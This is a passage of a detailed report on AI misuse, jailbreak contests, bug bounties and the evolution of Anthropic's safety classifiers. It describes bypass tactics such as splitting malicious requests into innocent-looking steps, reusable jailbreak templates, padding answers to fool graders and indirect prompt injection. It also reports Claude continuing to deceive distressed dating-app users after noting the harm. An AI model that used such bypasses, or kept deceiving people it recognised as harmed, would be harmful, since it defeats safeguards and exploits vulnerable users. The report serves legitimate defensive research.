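Fraudsters can get a lot of help from a model without making any request that looks forbidden. The largest example in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI characters, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The characters outnumbered human workers three to one, and the workers handled video calls and anything else that might expose the deception. Users bought coins to keep talking.

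Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so guardrails that check one conversation at a time had very little chance of stopping the operation. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It says checks for networks of resold and fake accounts often catch operations of this kind.

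OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes romance scams, covert influence campaigns and Chinese "cyber special operations". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that the cases also included fake legal services and the harassment of individuals by people linked to a state. In one influence campaign, investigators matched a batch of comments that an account had generated in ChatGPT to posts from six accounts on X. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

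OpenAI stresses that most of this misuse is ordinary. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Scammers and propagandists add ChatGPT to websites and social media accounts they already run, and may use several companies' models for different steps. A ban from one company therefore only inconveniences a group that can move the same task to another.

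Influence operations often produce a lot of text that few people read. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency supported different political sides in different countries. The sites shared infrastructure, which helped investigators connect them to one account. Few real people responded to the articles, and Anthropic placed the operation in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence campaigns by how far they spread.

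A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category because it already had a radio station. Its coordinator used Claude to write scripts and posts and to recommend which staff to fire. The coordinator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary network, then removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

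Google found similar ambitions in August 2026. One contractor was building a system to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through phones in the cloud, and hoped to sell it to its own government and foreign clients.

### Ranking the risks by evidence

Case reports show that a kind of misuse occurs, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The ranking below therefore relies on whether several independent sources describe the same kind of misuse, and the last column shows how the newest reports affect the ranking.

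| Misuse | State of the evidence | Effect of the newest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, phishing and ordinary malware | Documented and common | Larger operations, with little change in method |
| Largely automated intrusion | Documented and rare in 2025 | Spreading to criminals and lone activists, though people still choose the targets |
| Software for conventional weapons | Documented in a few cases | A new category in Anthropic's September 2026 report |
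| Biological or chemical weapons | Feared, with no confirmed attempt in these reports | Five worrying research cases, with no finding of intent to harm |

Fraud and routine malware are by far the best-documented uses, appearing in forum posts, recovered logs and reports from all three companies. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that 67.3% had used Claude for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This percentage covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how many users write malware or how many were never caught.

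Largely automated intrusion has spread since November 2025, when Anthropic called the Chinese campaign the first reported case. Less than a year later, Anthropic was finding the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, and free tools now provide much of the necessary software. But nobody has published a count of these intrusions or compared it with the number carried out mainly by hand.

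Anthropic's new report is its first to cover conventional weapons. It describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and later introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. By then, the group had built simulation software that didn't depend on Claude.

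Nobody in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cases described here is known to have used AI to prepare a biological or chemical attack. Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists, and the company says it isn't claiming that they intended harm. In one case, Claude's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform that had passed on the request later began using another company's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. In another case, a bird flu researcher worked with Claude for weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical.

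The remaining three cases are harder to judge. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The classifier didn't intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, since Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't determine intent in such work and that only verified users should get the strongest biological abilities. This conclusion also favours Anthropic's own trusted access programmes.

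The lack of a confirmed attempt is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic notes that someone who states a plan to kill people is probably not very sophisticated, while a capable weapons programme would look like ordinary research. The company checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been put to harmful use.

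### Why the logs and the forums disagree

Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails were having real effects on criminals, while Talos concluded that they "did not provide much protection". Both can be right, because the two teams studied different people making different requests. Hughes's team read what thousands of forum members wrote, including many who had never built anything. Talos read the sessions of people who were already using AI agents, often against real targets, and who were careless enough to leave the evidence online. Company reports describe people whom investigators caught and chose to write about because their cases were unusual.

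The requests matter at least as much. Many forum members wanted a jailbreak that would unlock everything, while the people in Talos's logs asked for help with particular tasks that a professional might also request, such as scanning a website, which makes an unverified excuse far more plausible. The friction that Hughes's team described also mainly affects sellers, not individuals like these.

Anthropic reported that an Iranian group building surveillance tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. Claude's safeguards were less reliable when the group split the work into smaller, innocent-looking tasks. The guardrails would therefore look stronger in a study that counted only the direct requests than in one that examined the finished malware.

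None of these studies measures how often guardrails work, because that would require knowing how many people tried to get harmful help and how many of them failed. Hughes counted discussion threads, Talos published no total for its files, and Anthropic's 832 bans exclude anyone it failed to catch. The closest figure to a rate is the Iranian one of nine in ten, which comes from one group's requests to one company.

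Failed attempts also leave fewer traces, because someone who gives up after a refusal has only a short chat log and no server full of stolen data for researchers to find. Talos's collection therefore probably overstates how often attackers succeed. Its logs also reveal little about slower guardrails, such as account reviews and bans, because a file on an attacker's machine may end before the company acts. Forums may instead understate attackers' success, because people with a working jailbreak tend to stay quiet there.

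Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have gone where access was easier. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to use Fable's answers on cybersecurity problems to train their own model. When the safeguards got in the way, they moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker, and got some of what they wanted there.

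The companies that publish these reports also stand to gain from them. Cisco sells security products, and Biasini told companies "Don't trust model guardrails" and advised them to build their own protections. AI companies can use their reports to show vigilance and, less directly, to advertise how capable their models are. Hughes's team borrow the word "criti-hype" for alarm about AI that makes the technology look more powerful and so helps the industry attract investment. They apply it to warnings about AI taking control of the world, but reports of a nearly autonomous cyberattack could have a similar effect.

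These interests don't explain everything in the reports. Anthropic gains nothing obvious from admitting that Claude kept deceiving lonely people on dating apps, or that its safeguards missed some of the requests from a group building rockets, so these admissions deserve more trust than a percentage given without evidence.

The companies could settle much of the disagreement with data they already have. For the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic could publish how many harmful requests Claude refused, how many it answered before the ban, and how long each account lasted. Outsiders could then compare accounts on heavily guarded models with accounts on lightly guarded ones, although the data would still leave out anyone who had moved to an uncensored model.

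## Contests, bounties and commissioned tests

Logs and forums reveal attackers only after they have made a mistake or spoken in public. Developers also pay people to attack their models, and these tests produce figures that logs can't provide, such as how many people tried, how long they spent and how many failed.

Almost anyone can enter a contest, and the best performers win prizes. In a bug bounty, a company pays for valid reports, sometimes only from people it has approved. In a commissioned test, a developer asks specialists to attack a particular system. Many of the published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

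### From scope to retest

Anthropic limited the first bounty for its classifiers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wrote ten questions on those subjects that wouldn't give a successful participant any dangerous secrets. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a tester could make the same guardrails look strong or weak by choosing different questions.

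About 800 people applied for access through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Anthropic invited 405 of them after considering their experience, free time and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. Only 183 became active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 messages and running into the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic also explained the system's design to participants, which most real attackers would have to guess.

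To judge success, Anthropic compared each answer with what a version of the model without safety training would write. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well on the important details, and a universal jailbreak had to reach that level on all ten questions.

A language model graded the answers. It had a list of key facts for each question, taken from the unguarded model's answers, and gave points for each one it found. In an example Anthropic published, an answer in French earned 6 of 12 points, so translation didn't hide the content from the grader.

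The grader was still the weakest part of the test. Most of the best reports exploited it more than they defeated the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write such long answers that it picked up points through volume. When Anthropic ran a tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% earned a pass. Refusal training lowered that to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the prompts would have failed without any safeguards, so the 0.5% figure alone makes the classifiers look more effective than they were.

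Participants reported their jailbreaks by submitting the model's answers. For most of the programme, they could try once more after learning which answers had passed. One apparently complete bypass resulted from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a paragraph of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic concluded that testers should attack the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

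An error like that is simple to fix, but a jailbreak that depends on wording is harder because an attacker can reword it, as Shen and colleagues did with prompts that OpenAI had blocked. Retesting therefore needs to include both old jailbreaks and new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then attacked the model with its newest automated tools. The second test can catch a model that has only learned to recognise the old jailbreaks.

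### Four public tests

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a worldwide contest that Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues organised that year. In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest with AISI and several leading developers, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Anthropic's bounty and a later public demonstration of its classifiers were smaller but had a much harder goal.

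| Test | Participants | Effort | Successes | Money paid or offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 | More than 600,000 prompts | Nine of ten challenges solved | $37,500 |
| Agent challenge, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 rule-breaking responses | $171,800 |
| Anthropic's bounty, results published in 2025 | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
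| Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four cleared every level, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |

HackAPrompt's contestants attacked imitation apps, such as a translation bot, and had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. These goals let a program check every entry, and nobody had to produce dangerous text. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

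The organisers scored each successful prompt by multiplying the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10, by 100,000 minus the prompt's length in tokens. They doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for beating FLAN-T5, an open-weight model from Google. They had expected most people to attack GPT-3, which had fewer defences than ChatGPT, but it received only about a tenth of the prompts. The prizes strongly influenced which weaknesses contestants found.

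The HackAPrompt contest produced two very different attack success rates, and a researcher could honestly report either one. On the practice page, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts worked. Of the roughly 42,000 prompts that contestants submitted for scoring, 83% worked, because people mostly submitted prompts they had already seen succeed.

Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that developers can't protect an app just by adding instructions to the prompt. They published all the entries without first giving companies time to prepare, arguing that plenty of jailbreaks were already online. The collection became a resource for defenders and attackers, though the organisers found that at least 6,000 of the prompts worked only some of the time.

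Gray Swan's contest tested AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act for a user. In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant that was given the customer's age, 14, and had to refuse to buy a gun. Contestants didn't know which of 22 models they were attacking. Automated judges assessed each attempt, and experts from the UK and US institutes settled appeals.

Direct attacks by the user, the closest equivalent of a jailbreak, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1%. Contestants eventually made every model break every type of rule in the contest. The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the contest. Most of the models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 tries per rule.

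Attacks that beat the best-defended models also tended to work on weaker ones. One template, with a slot for any harmful request, worked on one of Google's models for 58% of the forbidden behaviours. Criminals can fill in the slot without a contestant's skill, so one person's discovery can help many people who couldn't have made it themselves.

Gray Swan now holds its contests regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds on indirect injection between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against working agent products. Developers may be more comfortable running these contests in public because an injection typically harms their own customers, and a successful entry doesn't have to contain dangerous information.

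### Anthropic's classifiers in public

None of the 113 reports in Anthropic's first bounty answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. When Anthropic required the full detail, no single report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. But this early version of the classifiers would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the bounty showed how well classifiers could work if a company accepted refusing that many ordinary requests.

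In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to get a guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. It announced cash prizes on the third day. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer. Valen Tagliabue, a hobbyist turned professional who had also been a winner of HackAPrompt, was the first to clear every level.

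Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be poisoner could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. The grader occasionally made the task harder by refusing to mark a submission, but Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of results.

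Willison objected to the goal Anthropic set because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still demonstrate "concerning gaps" in the protection. Anthropic's paper publishes the partial results, but its headline finding, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, leaves them out.

Anthropic defends its focus on universal jailbreaks partly by pointing out that a novice couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It uses a simple model to show how gaps add up over many steps. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets a partial one. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of getting one at every step would be about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty.

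Anthropic says the model is only an illustration, since it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The model also describes a beginner, whereas a trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs one good answer, so a partial jailbreak could be enough. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for skilled attackers, who are rarer but more likely to succeed.

### What companies pay for a jailbreak

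OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The next spring, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for a single prompt that worked on five questions.

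In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher rate also applied to GPT-5.5 until its testing ended on 27 July. The increase is a poor measure of how much harder jailbreaks had become to find. OpenAI had halved the number of questions since 2025, and companies can also raise a reward because they are more worried about harm or want to attract better testers.

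Applicants to the programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the GPT-5.5 bounty, the agreement covered prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy makes sense for methods that could help somebody make a weapon, but it also means that outsiders learn how many people tried, and how many succeeded, only if OpenAI tells them. HackAPrompt published everything, whereas Anthropic published counts and hours without releasing a working method, so a company can report results without giving away the attack.

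OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety problems that pays up to $7,500, according to Tom Quinn at Digit. In its March 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) excluded ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model rude or get it to repeat what anybody could find with a search engine. The programme covers ways of evading account restrictions, and prompt injections that hijack another person's agent at least half the time.

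OpenAI gave one reason for treating jailbreaks differently from ordinary software bugs when it launched its first bug bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Blocking a jailbreak may stop only one wording of it, unlike repairing a faulty login page, which usually solves the problem.

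Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for exceptional software flaws. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. But a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT usually earns at most $30,000 before bonuses, so the biology jailbreak pays better than most serious software flaws.

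These rewards look less generous per hour of work. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per hour participants spent, and its demonstration paid about $15 per hour, with all the money going to four winning entries. A skilled security tester could probably earn much more elsewhere. Many entrants were presumably there for the challenge or the reputation, like the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed, and companies got a great deal of testing cheaply.

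### How long experts need

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in late 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as they would have without safeguards. AISI therefore compares systems by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak.

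The time needed to jailbreak a leading AI system for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes on one system to more than seven hours on another released six months later. A publicly known method was enough for the first, but the second required a new one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

AISI's Xander Davies (2025) shows in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that the time needed to break a model varies widely by subject and company. One model took about five hours to break on biology and about ten minutes on other harms. Recent models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours. According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

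The large gap between companies makes the rise from ten minutes to seven hours harder to interpret, because AISI doesn't name the two systems. If they came from different companies, part of the rise could reflect how much each company spent on defence, not just six months of general progress. Davies also calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", since it depends on what his team already knows when it starts.

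Biology probably leads because companies put the most effort into it. It may also be easier to defend, since AISI notes that fields with fewer harmless uses allow stricter blocking without hindering legitimate work. Cybersecurity doesn't have that advantage. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when AISI tested the model in 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, even in multi-step agentic use.

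Using data from the Gray Swan contest, AISI found that differences in models' ability, measured by scores on a science exam, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. A capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a company invests in them.

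In January 2026 Anthropic reported how four versions of its defences had held up against paid testers trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious break" in the table is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks |
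|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Version guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None in about 1,736 hours |

The results improve steadily, but the counts of serious breaks are small. If the last version had been as weak as the one before it, testers would have found between one and two serious breaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The comparison with the first version is stronger, though luck alone would produce a result that good about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through.

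Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore shows only that the people who entered didn't succeed, given the tools and rewards they had.

Automation also makes expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, it may be more useful to measure computing time and the number of messages an attacker must send, each of which could alert the company. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, attackers had responded with more sophisticated systems.

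Companies' own reports on newer models are encouraging but don't measure the same thing. OpenAI, citing internal and external testing, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, including in long conversations. But the refusal rate OpenAI published doesn't indicate how long a determined expert would need to find a jailbreak that its own tests missed.

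AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, since the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. It doesn't expect several hours of extra work to stop every attacker. On this argument, safeguards that take seven hours to jailbreak are a worthwhile improvement on ones that take ten minutes, even though both are eventually broken.

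### The dispute over realism

Academic researchers often look for jailbreaks by having a program search through huge numbers of possible inputs. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that this work takes up too much of the literature, because people can write jailbreaks in plain language and rarely need a program to find one. Researchers have mostly ignored attacks that develop over a conversation, which the abstract calls very common.

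The evidence about real users mostly supports this. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs usually just claimed to have permission, and Kim and colleagues' volunteers used conversation. By contrast, most of the red teamers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single messages.

The talk also criticises what researchers count as success. Developers have relaxed some of their rules over time, so a benchmark may score an answer as a successful attack when the company now allows it. Graders can also be fooled, as Anthropic's was by padded answers.

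Even a jailbreak that works may give little help if it makes the model less capable. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A novice who relied on the second jailbreak would get mostly wrong answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

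The main reply is that testers have to find out what a determined attacker could do, not just what most attackers do now. The talk concedes that studying worst cases "has its place". Anthropic argues that the large difference between its two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find others that do less damage to the model. AISI's results support this, since its universal jailbreaks kept most of the model's accuracy. A method that is hard to discover can also be easy to reuse, as Gray Swan's fill-in template showed.

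As models become more capable, a successful jailbreak could also unlock more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI switched off the safeguards on several OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

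The test didn't involve a jailbreak, and its conditions made the attack easier. No security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, the results suggest that a jailbreak that fully unlocked a current model could be worth far more to a criminal than one from 2023, and worth more effort to find.

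The best kind of test depends on the harm. Many people commit fraud and ordinary hacking, so researchers can copy their methods from logs and forums. A sophisticated automated attack reveals little about what most of these offenders do. Nobody in the company reports is known to have used AI to prepare a biological attack, so testers have no typical offender to imitate. They can reasonably assume a skilled and patient one, since a single success could be catastrophic.

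A grader that counts matching facts can't show whether the answers would help anybody, and AISI cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or usable by a novice. AISI has measured more directly how much models help people. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Researchers could test jailbreaks the same way, by giving one group a jailbroken model's answers and another group a search engine.

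## How guardrails changed after attacks

Developers rarely name the attack that led them to change a guardrail. For example, researchers had to infer from changes in ChatGPT's answers that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against the jailbreak prompts shared in 2023. A model can also become stricter because a government objected or a training method improved. Most of the documented links between an attack and a change concern Anthropic, because it publishes a lot about its classifiers and why it changes them.

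### Hobbyists' prompts as training data

Developers need many examples of jailbreaks to train models to resist them, and hobbyists had already written many. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics that real users had tried on chatbots, some found by hand and others by GPT-4. A tactic is one ingredient of a jailbreak, such as setting a request inside a story, and a single prompt can combine several. The researchers built new attacks from these tactics and compared them with existing methods on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They also produced a collection called WildJailbreak, with separate prompts for training and testing, because a model trained on the test prompts would look safer than it was.

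When Anthropic described its first classifiers in 2025, it gave DAN and "God-Mode" as examples of the universal jailbreaks it wanted to stop, and credited the second to Pliny the Liberator. To prepare the classifiers for new attacks, Anthropic gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new ones. A public technique can therefore keep shaping guardrails after the original prompt has stopped working.

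Anthropic also used ordinary users' chats to tune its newer classifiers. In testing, it adjusted them to block about one in a thousand conversations from the logs that Zhao and colleagues had collected. Some of those users pasted in jailbreaks, but mostly to get erotica. The logs should contain very little that a weapons classifier ought to block, so nearly everything it does block is a mistake.

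Training a whole model on new attacks is slow. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes retraining only a guard model, a classifier placed in front of the main model, as soon as someone notices a new jailbreak. The few examples available are too little for the guard to learn from, so another model writes many variations of them, and the developer trains the guard on the result. In the researchers' tests, this greatly reduced the success of the attacks they had observed and also helped against unfamiliar ones, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly.

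The method depends on someone noticing the attack, so it does little against groups that keep their prompts private.

### Classifiers built from a written list

Security researchers' influence is easiest to follow in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after their "constitution", a plain-English list of what a classifier should and shouldn't block. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic found that including permitted topics was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

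Anthropic then turned the list into training examples. A model without safety training wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software removed accidental refusals, translated and reworded the examples, and disguised some with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic added harmless material from contractors and used no customers' conversations. It can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real cases.

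The first version had separate input and output classifiers. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to set up a code with the model. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set level. It had to predict harm early because text cannot be withdrawn once a user has read it. To train it to do this, Anthropic gave each partial answer the same label as the complete one.

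In automated tests with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%.

#### The second version

Attackers could already get answers in code words, and further testing showed that they could also scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesign that dealt with both problems and then with the cost.

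The single classifier that replaced the old pair made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it used 50% more computing. Anthropic next put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier never refuses anything and only passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one, so its false alarms use a little extra computing but don't annoy the user. In testing, it passed on about 10% of traffic.

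The largest reduction in computation came from replacing the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of numbers the language model produces internally as it writes. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. Anthropic calculated that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

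Anthropic trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens, because a probe that reacted to single words would block many harmless answers. Training also focused on the passages that the probe scored highest for harm. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless opening of any answer that later became dangerous.

The finished system sends about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combined score works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

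| Version | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious breaks per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computation. If the first design added about 24%, the last would add less than 1%. The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% of 2025, but its own rebuilt copy of the first design refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different subjects or a different threshold. The last version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic found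 that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the refusal rate for chemists could be much higher than the average.

### One report that changed a model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a single attack and its consequences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off the model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

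Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

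By Anthropic's account, its quickest and best-documented fix addressed an attack that gave criminals nothing new. The company had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but it named the models that could do the same, so outsiders could check its claim. It also says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's reaction seems to have mattered more to the fix than the danger of the jailbreak did.

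Anthropic explains the bypass with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, including those from honest users, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it believed that every jailbreak reported by then had stayed within the margin or gone just beyond it.

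With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began letting users search for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them. The new model therefore openly does most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but part of that drop comes from the rule change rather than from the classifier applying the rules more accurately.

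After the suspension, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. On its draft severity scale, the worst jailbreaks get an immediate response and lesser ones can wait. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that a researcher and colleagues from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT security team described several ways round Claude's protections in July. The researcher says these methods still work and that the company doesn't answer emails. Anthropic may have judged the methods minor, but a researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether that is the reason or the report was ignored, and may publish the next method instead of reporting it.

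### Why a few fields get the strongest protection

Developers could in principle train a classifier for every kind of misuse, but the computing required was one reason not to. Ten separate classifiers, each using as much computing as the first version, would have more than tripled the total needed to run the model. Probes have largely solved that problem, but wrongful refusals still add up. If each of the ten wrongly refused 0.38% of requests, with no overlap, together they would block about one request in 26 by mistake.

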